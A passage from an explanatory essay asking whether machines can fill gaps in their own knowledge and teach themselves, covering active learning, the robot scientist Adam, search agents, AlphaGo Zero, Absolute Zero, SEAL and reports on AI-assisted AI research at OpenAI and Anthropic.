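The learner should therefore ask about eggs first. If the answer is yes, it asks about feathers, which separate the penguin from the turtle. If the answer is no, it asks about gills, which separate the shark from the dolphin. Two questions are always enough. A learner that starts with gills may finish after one question, but it may need three, and the average is 2.25.

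Choosing the second question based on the first answer saves a question. A learner that had to choose all its questions in advance from eggs, feathers and gills would need all three, because no two of them separate all four animals.

Real answers are often less clear than these. A learner can take this into account with an equivalent form of the formula:

expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the truth is known

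Choudhury and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate information gain in a game where a model has to guess a famous man. The model might ask whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is very uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but the uncertainty would still be 0.88 bits if his identity were already known, so the question gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits, because knowing his identity would reduce the uncertainty from 0.97 bits to 0.17. A learner should therefore not simply ask the question whose answer it can least predict, since that question may have no clear answer.

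### Adam, the robot scientist

The same approach works with physical experiments. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and his colleagues reported that a robot called Adam had generated hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast on its own and tested them. Adam is an automated laboratory with a freezer, incubators, robot arms and a computer, and it can start about 1,000 experiments a day.

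Enzymes drive the chemical reactions that keep yeast alive. Each enzyme is a protein encoded by one or more genes. For some reactions, biologists were confident that an enzyme existed but did not know which gene encoded it. They called these orphan enzymes. Adam had a model of yeast metabolism, written as logical statements that linked genes to enzymes and enzymes to reactions. In this model, an orphan enzyme was linked to a reaction but not to a gene.

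In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King describes how Adam searched its database for a gene that encodes the orphan enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase in an organism other than yeast, and found one in the brown rat. It then compared the rat protein with yeast proteins. Similar proteins often share an ancestor and a function, so when Adam found three yeast genes with similar sequences, it hypothesized that each encoded the enzyme.

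To test the hypotheses, Adam took yeast strains from its freezer, each lacking one of the three genes. It grew them with chemicals involved in the reaction and measured their growth by how much light passed through the cultures. The differences in growth were small, because biologists had already found the genes whose removal has an obvious effect. Adam used machine learning to judge whether the differences meant anything.

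Adam gave each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a cost, the price of its chemicals. It aimed to eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. This is close to maximizing expected information gain, but it also accounts for price. Finding the best series of experiments is computationally very hard, so Adam used an approximation. King reports that this method solved problems faster and more cheaply than choosing the cheapest experiment each time.

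Adam tested 20 hypotheses. King's team checked Adam's conclusions against other sources and with their own experiments, and found that seven were already known, one appeared to be wrong and 12 were new to science. In those seven cases, Adam had gone looking for the genes because its database was incomplete, so it was filling gaps in its own knowledge even though biologists already had the answers.

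The evidence for the 12 new results is uneven. The team's manual experiments confirmed all three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase, but most of the other conclusions relied on Adam's indirect measurements of growth. Two years after publication, King knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce the results.

Adam's builders supplied its facts about yeast, the rule that similar proteins may have similar functions, the collection of strains and the goal. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its scientists helped to build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. A technician had to step in when the hardware or software broke down. King accepts that there is some justification for calling Adam an assistant rather than an independent scientist.

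The model already had a place for each missing gene, much as a customer database has an empty field for a phone number, so Adam did not find a kind of gap nobody had thought of. Someone can ask the customer for a missing phone number, but nobody could tell Adam which genes encoded the enzymes in its 12 new results. Adam had to propose an answer, work out what would follow if it were true, and choose an experiment that could prove it wrong.

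### Finding the missing fact

Language models can ask questions in plain words, so they don't need a hand-built model of yeast. Li and colleagues tested whether they ask the right questions by giving them problems that each lacked exactly one fact. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model had to say how many were left. It chose from a list of possible questions, and the right one was how many eggs she had at the start.

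The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right question over 80% of the time in school mathematics, but only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and in planning how to stack blocks. The lower scores are still well above guessing, because those problems had far longer lists of options. Models often failed to find the right question even for problems they could solve when given all the information.

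In August 2026, Huang and colleagues extended this work to problems that are missing several facts. Their test, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In most of the test, a model can ask for one fact per turn. After it gets the value, it decides whether to ask again or answer.

The researchers tried to keep models from succeeding by guessing. On an older medical test, a fairly small model had answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete starting information alone. MT-InfoSeek therefore includes several versions of each problem, with the same starting information but different correct answers, so a model that always guesses the most likely answer will get most versions wrong. The researchers also scored whether the facts a model collected were enough to determine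 the answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

The clearest results come from the logic problems. When models were asked how many facts were missing from incomplete problems, only 0.6% of their answers were that nothing was missing. A machine that never detects gaps would treat such problems as ready to solve, and the models rarely did. Because the figure covers only incomplete problems, it doesn't show that the models would correctly identify a complete one.

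The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two or more were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time on average. With two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They also struggled to identify the missing facts. With two missing, no model picked the exact set more than 40% of the time, and with three missing, none reached 20%. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. When given all the missing facts, they answered the logic problems correctly, so weak reasoning does not explain these failures.

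Many models stopped asking questions too early and answered anyway. When a model's first question missed the facts that mattered but its second found one, it collected enough information almost as often as when its first question was good. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models compared. The more facts were missing, the more closely success depended on how long a model kept asking.

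Huang and colleagues also read the visible reasoning that the models produced before the first question. Models were more likely to recover from a bad start if that reasoning had mentioned the facts they needed. Recognising that something was missing made almost no difference. The models were much better at recognising a gap than at identifying what would fill it.

In the medical problems, the order of the questions also mattered. A doctor who sees a patient with pelvic pain first needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic, because this changes which examination comes next. Models that gathered facts in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions, even when they had every necessary fact by the end.

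Asking a model to name the missing information can also help it decide whether there is a gap at all. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found that a model's first judgement is unreliable. Given a text that said Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to their tour, the same model answered on one run that the text gave their income from the tour and on another that it did not. Jain and Garimella asked a small model five times what was missing, took the most typical reply, and had GPT-4o check whether the text lacked it. This beat two earlier methods on nine of 11 sets of questions. It did worse on the other two, and on one of those its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 78.1% for an earlier method.

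### Calculating the best question

Researchers can improve a model's questions by adding the calculation that active learning uses. Choudhury and colleagues did this for the game of 20 Questions. On each turn, their program carries out five steps:

1. It asks the language model for possible answers and discards those that conflict with earlier replies.
2. It asks the model for several candidate questions.
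3. It estimates the expected information gain of each one, using the model's own probabilities for how each possible answer would affect the reply.
4. It asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the reply to the history.

The model generates the animals or people the program might have to guess, rather than taking them from a supplied list, so the possibilities are limited only by what the model can generate.

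Across six models and three kinds of target, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average compared with simply asking the model for a good question. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results for GPT-4o, with 100 targets of each kind:

| How GPT-4o's questions were chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
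| The model wrote one question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picked one of the candidates by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The program calculated the gain but kept possible answers that conflicted with earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The third row shows the usual failure. GPT-4o kept proposing answers that earlier replies had already ruled out, and it became too sure of a few of them. A calculation based on those possibilities targets the wrong gap in the model's knowledge, and on animals and things it did worse than no calculation. The model had the knowledge to spot the conflicts, since it checked each possibility when the program prompted it to, but it did not do so reliably by itself.

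In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on a version of Battleship. One player, the captain, has 40 shots to sink the ships hidden on a board of 64 squares, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. To choose a question, the program generates many boards that fit what the captain knows, turns each candidate question into short code, and runs the code on every board. The most informative question is one that gets a yes on about half of the boards.

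The partner sometimes makes mistakes, and the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is wrong. A 10% chance of error has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so a perfectly balanced question yields 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information instead of a full bit.

Without help, the small model Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on things the captain could already have worked out. With the calculation, the figure fell to 0.2%. But better questions alone hardly improved its play, because it did not use the answers well when it aimed. When the program also calculated where to shoot and when to stop asking, the model's win rate against human players, measured by comparing games on the same boards, rose from 8% to 82%, and its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%.

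Huang and colleagues found the same separation between asking and inferring in 20 Questions. They gave several models an identical, finished series of questions and answers, and some models identified the target much more often than others. A model can fail to fill a gap in its knowledge because it asks a poor question or because it draws the wrong inference from the answer.

People wrote these calculations and, for Battleship, the program that generates possible boards, so the improvement in Llama 4 Scout is partly the researchers' achievement. GPT-5's performance is harder to credit to them. It rarely asked a redundant question and used about eight questions per game, as the human players did, while the weaker models used nearly all 15. Adding the calculations for questions and shots did not significantly improve its play. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use an effective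 strategy of its own, although nobody programmed it with one for this game.

### Deciding when to search

Language models today most often fill gaps in their knowledge by searching the web. In early systems, the software looked up documents for every question and added them to the model's context. In newer ones, which researchers call search agents, the model decides whether to search, what query to use and whether to search again after reading the results.

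Developers often train this behaviour by reinforcement learning. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes how the search engine becomes part of the training environment. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model reasons in text and writes search requests between two special markers. The software runs each search and returns the results for the model to reason about. The two models in the main experiments did 41% and 20% better than standard methods of adding retrieved documents. *ReSearch* (2025) used the same kind of training, with no examples of reasoning steps for the model to imitate and a reward based on simple signals from the final outcome.

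Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't teach it to search only when it needs to, because needless searches don't reduce the reward. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say a model over-searches when it looks up something it could have answered from memory, and under-searches when it relies on memory and gets something wrong. To detect over-searching, they had the model answer each of its search requests without the search engine. If the answer matched its conclusion after searching, they counted the search as needless. To detect under-searching, they had another model check for errors in the steps where the original model hadn't searched.

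They then added a bonus to the reward. When the final answer is right and in the correct format, the reward is

reward = 1 + b × (good steps ÷ all steps)

where b is the largest possible bonus and a good step is one with neither fault. If b is 0.4 and a model takes four steps, one of which is a needless search, it earns 1 + 0.4 × 3/4, or 1.3. Without the needless search it would have earned 1.4. A wrong answer earns no bonus however efficient the search was, so the model can't profit by avoiding searches it needs.

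With this training, needless searches fell from over 27% of all searches in earlier work to 2.3%. The definition of a needless search is a little harsh, because a model that is only half sure of an answer has good reason to check it, even if the answer turns out to be right. Under-searching was harder to reduce. Even in the best case, 29.0% of the steps that relied on memory contained a mistake. These models were small, with 3 or 7 billion weights, but the same imbalance appeared when models had to indicate whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, and they missed many of the gaps in their knowledge.

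Access to search can also make a model less likely to report that a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. Half of the questions had answers, and the other half could not be answered as written. Examples of the second kind are who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, since "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state.

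Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% on average. On the unanswerable questions, models with search correctly declined to answer less often. Xie and colleagues put the average fall at 12.8%, but much of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The more robust finding is that models keep searching after it stops helping. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven, while its ability to decline kept getting worse. Models declined more often when the search results included statements that the answer was unknown.

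Agents can search many times and still search poorly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined nearly 5,000 attempts by six agents to answer questions that need many searches. For five of the six, most errors occurred because the agent never found the evidence it needed, which the study attributes to the agents' search requests rather than the search engine.

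*NoteVQA* (2026) gives a likely reason. It tested a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 252 questions from online communities, and search improved the results only slightly. Successful and unsuccessful attempts used similar numbers of searches. In many failures, the agent settled on a wrong hypothesis early and then looked for evidence to support it. This is the opposite of active learning, which needs at least two hypotheses and a question that could tell them apart. An agent that thinks a photograph shows a certain species of moth should look for the feature that distinguishes that species from similar ones, not for more pictures of it.

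### The objection that a search is only another programmed step

A sceptic may accept all of this and still say that looking something up is just another step in a program. In one sense that is plainly true, because people wrote the software that runs the search, just as they wrote the code that emails a customer about a missing phone number.

The programmer who wrote the customer database specified which gap to look for, when to act and what to ask. The developers of a search agent supply the search tool, the format for using it and the reward, but the model learns in training which questions need a search and what to search for. The developers could not specify these choices for every question that people might ask.

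The objection would be stronger if agents searched regardless of what they knew. An agent that looked up everything would give no more evidence that it could detect its own ignorance than an ape that peers into every tube, whether or not it saw the food go in. Wu and colleagues provide evidence that trained agents are more selective. After training, their models rarely searched when they could have given the same answer without help, so they searched mostly where their knowledge ran out. The models also made mistakes in steps where they didn't search, which shows that they were far from fully sensitive to the gaps in their knowledge. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of check to train the models and to measure the result, which may make the results look better than they are. But the training rewarded good decisions about when to search and did not supply the facts that the models then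 found.

Another form of the objection is that an agent searching the web finds only what people put there. This matters to whether machines can discover something new to everyone, but not to whether they can fill gaps in their own knowledge. A student who looks up the boiling point of ethanol has filled a gap, although a chemist measured it long ago. The agent's new knowledge is more fragile than the student's because the answer enters only its context and not its weights. Adam's answers came from the growth of yeast rather than from other people's writing.

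The sceptic has a stronger case about where the questions come from. Adam could investigate which gene encodes an enzyme, but it had no way to investigate whether its model of genes and enzymes left something out. The program for 20 Questions generates its own possibilities and questions, but it starts with the information that there is a hidden target to identify. In each of these systems, people set the overall problem, and the machine worked out which smaller questions would help to solve it.

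## What teaching oneself requires

Looking up a fact fills one gap in a person's knowledge. Teaching oneself means becoming able to do something one couldn't do before. Someone who learns to bake bread without a teacher makes loaf after loaf, cuts each one open to see how it turned out, and remembers next month what went wrong. When she sees that her crusts are good but her loaves are dense, she reads up on how long dough should rise. Her self-education has four parts:

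1. She produces her own practice by baking.
2. She judges the result by cutting the loaf open.
3. She keeps what she has learned, so that the next loaf is better.
4. She decides what to study, in this case how dough rises.

People would call a baker self-taught even though she did not invent flour and probably started from somebody's recipe. Likewise, a machine shouldn't fail the test merely because its makers gave it something to start from. The perceptron that learned the AND function fails because a person chose the subject and supplied the examples and the right answers, even though its weights stored what it learned.

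### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel's checkers program practised against a copy of itself, but it judged positions by features that Samuel had chosen. The version of AlphaGo that played move 37 in 2016 had first learned to imitate human experts' moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that had neither kind of help. It learned only by self-play, that is, from games it played against itself.

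AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats a loop:

1. Search. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play from the current position, using the network to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate where they lead. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
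2. Self-play. The program makes a move that the search favours, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. Weight update. The training software adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.

The search has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly examined. It gives each move a score:

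score = average value so far + c × network's probability × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here a visit is one explored line that began with the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has explored 100 lines. Move A has 81 visits, an average value of 0.50, and a probability of 60% from the network. Its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 82, or 0.57. Move B has 19 visits, an average value of 0.45, and a probability of 40%. Its score is 0.45 + 0.4 × 10 ÷ 20, or 0.65. The next line therefore starts with B, which has a slightly lower average value but far fewer visits.

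The weight update reduces an error with two main parts:

error = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

In the first part, z is 1 if the player won and −1 if the player lost, and v is the network's forecast. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, this part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the update raises the forecast in similar positions. In the second part, each π is the probability that the search gave a move, and each p is the probability that the network gave it. If the network gave a move 40% and the search gave it 70%, the update raises the network's 40%. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.

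AlphaGo Zero could improve by learning from its own moves because looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict what the search would find, so the next search starts from better guesses. The rules of Go also determine who won, regardless of what the network predicted. Search still made the finished program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network alone rated 3,055 and the network with search rated 5,185.

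Silver and colleagues report that they gave the program the exact rules, including the legal moves in every position and how to score a finished game. The network's structure matched the grid of the board, and the training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. They also chose the type of network and the learning method. They gave the program no human games, opening sequences or hand-made features, and they left out a rule of thumb, used by all earlier Go programs, against filling in one's own protected spaces.

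The first version trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

The researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero also found many standard corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer some previously unknown variations. It was slow to understand ladders, which are long capturing sequences, although people learn them in their first lessons.

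AlphaGo Zero clearly did the first and third parts of self-education, because it produced its own games and stored what it learned in its weights. It judged those games by rules that people had written, as any human player does. People also chose the subject, and the program could not have switched to chess, but its own play determined which Go positions it practised.

### A model that sets its own exercises

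Go is unusually easy to practise alone, because a computer can simulate every move exactly and the rules always determine a winner. Programming has some of the same advantages, since running code shows what it produces. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this to have a language model write its own exercises.

One model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task has a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. For example, the program might sort the digits of a number from largest to smallest, so that the input 4172 gives 7421. The model can turn this into three kinds of exercise:

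- Given the program and 4172, predict the output.
- Given the program and 7421, find an input that produces it. Here 1247 is as good an answer as 4172.
- Given several inputs, their outputs and a short description, write the program.

The verifier, which checks whether a learner's attempt succeeded, is software that runs Python code. It runs each proposed program to confirm that it works and to get the correct output, then runs it again to check that the output stays the same. When the model later tries to solve the exercise, the software checks its answer. If the exercise is to write a program, the software tests the model's program on examples the model has not seen.

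The model should set exercises that are neither trivial nor hopeless. Zhao and colleagues therefore have it attempt each new exercise several times and record the share of attempts that succeed, s. The reward for setting the exercise is

- 0 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − s otherwise

With four attempts, an exercise that the model solves every time or never earns a reward of 0. One that it solves once has a success rate of 0.25 and earns 0.75, and one that it solves three times earns 0.25. The model gets a separate reward for each correct answer, and training adjusts the same weights for both jobs.

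This reward steers the model towards things it can't yet do reliably, so it works as a rough detector of gaps in the model's skill. It is highest for exercises that the model only just manages to solve, whereas a measure of uncertainty such as entropy would be highest for those it solves half the time. The reward can also go to exercises that the model solves only by luck. For example, if a program multiplies two very long numbers and reports whether a digit in the middle is odd, a model that guesses the output will be right about half the time. The exercise can then keep earning about 0.5 while teaching the model nothing.

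Zhao and colleagues compared the result with models that had practised on problems written or selected by people. All of them started from versions of the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. The scores are average percentages on standard tests:

| Model | Practice problems from people | Coding | Mathematics | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
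| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1, trained on coding | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ, trained on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero, trained on mathematics | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The 15.2-point improvement in mathematics is the most surprising figure, because every exercise was about code. Models trained on coding problems supplied by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. But models trained on mathematics problems still did better than Absolute Zero in mathematics, and Absolute Zero's lead in coding was only 0.3 points.

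"Zero data" describes only the self-play training, because the model had already learned to write programs from a huge amount of human text and code before self-play began. Zhao and colleagues gave it one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and said it could have managed without one. Prior knowledge strongly affected how much a model gained. The versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, and the smallest seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it had practised while the larger ones continued. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from problems people had prepared.

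### Practice without a reliable verifier

A learner can run a program to see what it prints, but no such test exists for whether an essay is convincing or an explanation of the French Revolution is right. A model can try to judge its own work instead. In one common method, it answers a question many times and the training software treats the most frequent answer as correct.

A model can improve by training on its own most common answers if those answers are usually right. Suppose it answers one question correctly in 60% of its attempts. Training makes that answer more frequent. But if it gives the same wrong answer to another question 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, training rewards the wrong answer, and after enough rounds the model may never give the correct one. It also looks more certain than before, because its attempts agree.

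In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained models on mathematics this way. At first the models improved about as much as models trained with the correct answers. With longer training they learned to produce answers that agreed with one another whether or not they were right, and their performance collapsed. *R-Zero* (2025) combined majority voting with a model that sets increasingly hard problems for another to solve. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

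A sceptic can reasonably conclude that these machines need something outside themselves to correct them, but so do people. Someone who learns English only from books may mispronounce "awry" for decades, because silent reading never corrects the mistake. The baker can check the result by cutting the loaf open. Adam, the robot scientist, could check its hypotheses by seeing whether yeast grew, although an experiment takes far longer than running a line of code.

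A verifier also limits what a machine will learn from it. If the reward depends only on whether a program's output matches the expected output, training does not encourage code that people can read. A good verifier isn't enough either, as the smallest Absolute Zero model did not improve steadily even though its exercises were checked perfectly. Still, a machine can learn things that its verifier does not contain. The rules of Go did not include the new corner sequences, and the software that runs Python had no information about which exercises would make a model better at mathematics.

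### What happens when the session ends

The sceptic's strongest point about today's machines is that most deployed language models do not keep what they learn, which is the third part of teaching oneself. AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero changed their weights during training, but most deployed models' weights stay fixed while people use them, so whatever the models look up is lost when the session ends.

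The same happens to skills. A user might spend an afternoon teaching a model how her company likes its reports written, and the last report may be much better than the first. The next morning the model is as it was before she started. Developers can use records of such conversations to train a later model, but they decide whether and when.

One remedy is an external memory. The software around the model saves notes from a session in a file or database. In a later session, the software searches for notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context, so the model can use a fact it looked up last week without any change to its weights. This is a fair way to retain knowledge, since people also rely on diaries and address books.

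Saving notes is a poor substitute for practice, however. The software has to find the right note at the right moment, and the context can hold only so much text. A mistaken note can mislead the model in every session that uses it. Some skills also don't fit into notes. Someone who can't play the violin still won't be able to after reading a complete record of another person's lessons, and AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions from millions of games that no list of tips could replace.

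### Models that change their own weights

A more ambitious remedy is to let a model write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes study notes about it, such as a list of its implications. Software then trains the model on those notes. During SEAL's own training, the researchers asked the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again, and rewarded notes that led to better answers. The model thus learned to write notes that were more useful for its training.

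The model answered 33.5% of the questions after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on its own notes. Training on notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave a slightly lower score. This is good evidence that a model can turn something it has read into lasting knowledge, but the researchers supplied the passages and the test questions.

When SEAL had to learn one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a learner with two weights shows why it happens. Suppose it predicts a number from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, by adding w₁ × x₁ and w₂ × x₂, and both weights start at 0.

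- In the first lesson, both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. The weights rise together until each is 1.
- In the second lesson, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the answer is 3. Only w₁ affects the prediction, so it rises to 3 while w₂ stays at 1.

The learner now answers the second question correctly. But asked the first one again, it answers 3 + 1, or 4, instead of 2. It forgot the first lesson because the second didn't repeat the first question. The two lessons don't conflict, since weights of 3 and −1 would get both questions right. If the lessons alternate, the learner gradually arrives at those weights.

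Each of a large language model's billions of weights may play a part in many things the model knows, so training it on new material can make it forget some of what it learned before. Developers can avoid much of this forgetting by mixing old material with the new, but this takes a lot of computation if the model must retrain on much of the old material for every new fact. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, probably in part because every game of Go uses most of what a player needs to know.

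The SEAL researchers did not train the model to retain earlier lessons, so the decline does not show how well a model could retain them. They suggest having the model write test questions while the original passage is still in its context, so that it could later check what it has forgotten. *STABLE* (2025) adds a step to SEAL's method that measures how much each update would disturb what the model already knows, and rejects the update or makes it smaller if the damage would be too great. This protects old knowledge, but when an update is rejected, the model does not learn the new lesson.

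Continual learning means lasting learning after deployment without losing what was learned before. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) describes a method for this that uses a model with a large store of memory weights. The model uses only a few of these weights for any given text, so training on a new fact can be limited to the ones most relevant to it. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on an older test of general knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed all the weights. This is a great improvement, but such losses would soon add up in a model that had to learn every day.

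Two well-known AI researchers think language models have a more basic problem than forgetting. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that the models are "about mimicking people" and "not about figuring out what to do". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in remarks Alliancy published in September 2026.

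Sutton's description fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text. It fits Absolute Zero less well, because nobody showed that model how to solve the exercises it set itself. His criticism is stronger for a deployed model, which can fail at an action a thousand times without becoming any less likely to try it in a new session. Neither man gives the sceptic a reason to say "never", because both think other machines could do better than language models. Sutton wants machines to learn from the consequences of their own actions, and LeCun is looking for a different design that would learn how the world works.

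### AI that helps build AI

AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones. If a model could find its own weaknesses, work out how to correct them and train an improved version, it might do all four parts of self-education. Most figures on how close models are to doing this come from the companies themselves.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days from AI agents for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify which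 tasks had succeeded.

People also still made most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into kinds of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. The company says people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Later that month Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, where a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the model completes most of the task. At level 5, the system would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. Anthropic found no work at that level in any area it measured. It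 based its figures on internal messages and documents, so they are also self-reported.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an independent test of research agents, which were given the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a success rate, but they suggest that running experiments is easier for these agents than producing research that experts accept, even when people supply the question.

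METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

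Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another figure, that staff using the best internal model were about 12 times as productive, is an average of their self-reports.

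Anthropic and METR also disagreed about when Anthropic's models crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for AI help that doubles the pace at which AI improves, and in August it did not think its models had reached it. METR replied in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the doubling threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

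A faster pace does not mean that the models are teaching themselves. A company could double its progress by giving every researcher a better assistant, while the researchers still chose every question. The Indian Express reports that much of the acceleration came from using models as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

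The table scores each kind of system on the four parts of self-education:

| System | Produces practice | Judges the result | Keeps what it learned | Decides what to study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes, by the rules of Go | Yes, in its weights | Only within Go |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | Yes, by running code | Yes, in its weights | Partly, within three kinds of coding task |
| Deployed model with web search | Rarely | Partly | No | Partly, when it chooses what to look up |
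| The same model with external memory | Rarely | Partly | Partly, as notes | Partly |
| SEAL | Partly, from passages it is given | No, researchers supply the questions | Partly, but it forgets | No |
| AI research agents in 2026 | Yes, by running experiments | Partly, with people making the main judgements | Partly, through code and data for later models | Mostly no |

### Whether training a successor counts

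Even if an AI system did all the work of building the next one, a sceptic could object that it had taught another system rather than itself, because its own weights would be unchanged. Similarly, a music teacher whose pupil becomes a better pianist than she is has not improved her own playing.

AlphaGo Zero shows why a system can be said to have taught itself even if its weights have changed. During training, each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The network that beat AlphaGo Master therefore had very different weights from the one that began with random moves. It still makes sense to say that AlphaGo Zero taught itself, because each version developed from an earlier one and learned from games its predecessors had played.

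A new language model may have a much weaker connection to the old one. Suppose Claude writes software that makes training faster, and engineers use it to train a new model from random weights. The new model benefits from Claude's work but doesn't start with what Claude knew. This is closer to a teacher building a better school than to a student learning something. The connection would be stronger if Claude found that it was bad at a certain kind of proof, wrote exercises to correct this, checked the solutions, and passed the improvement on to a version that started from Claude's weights.

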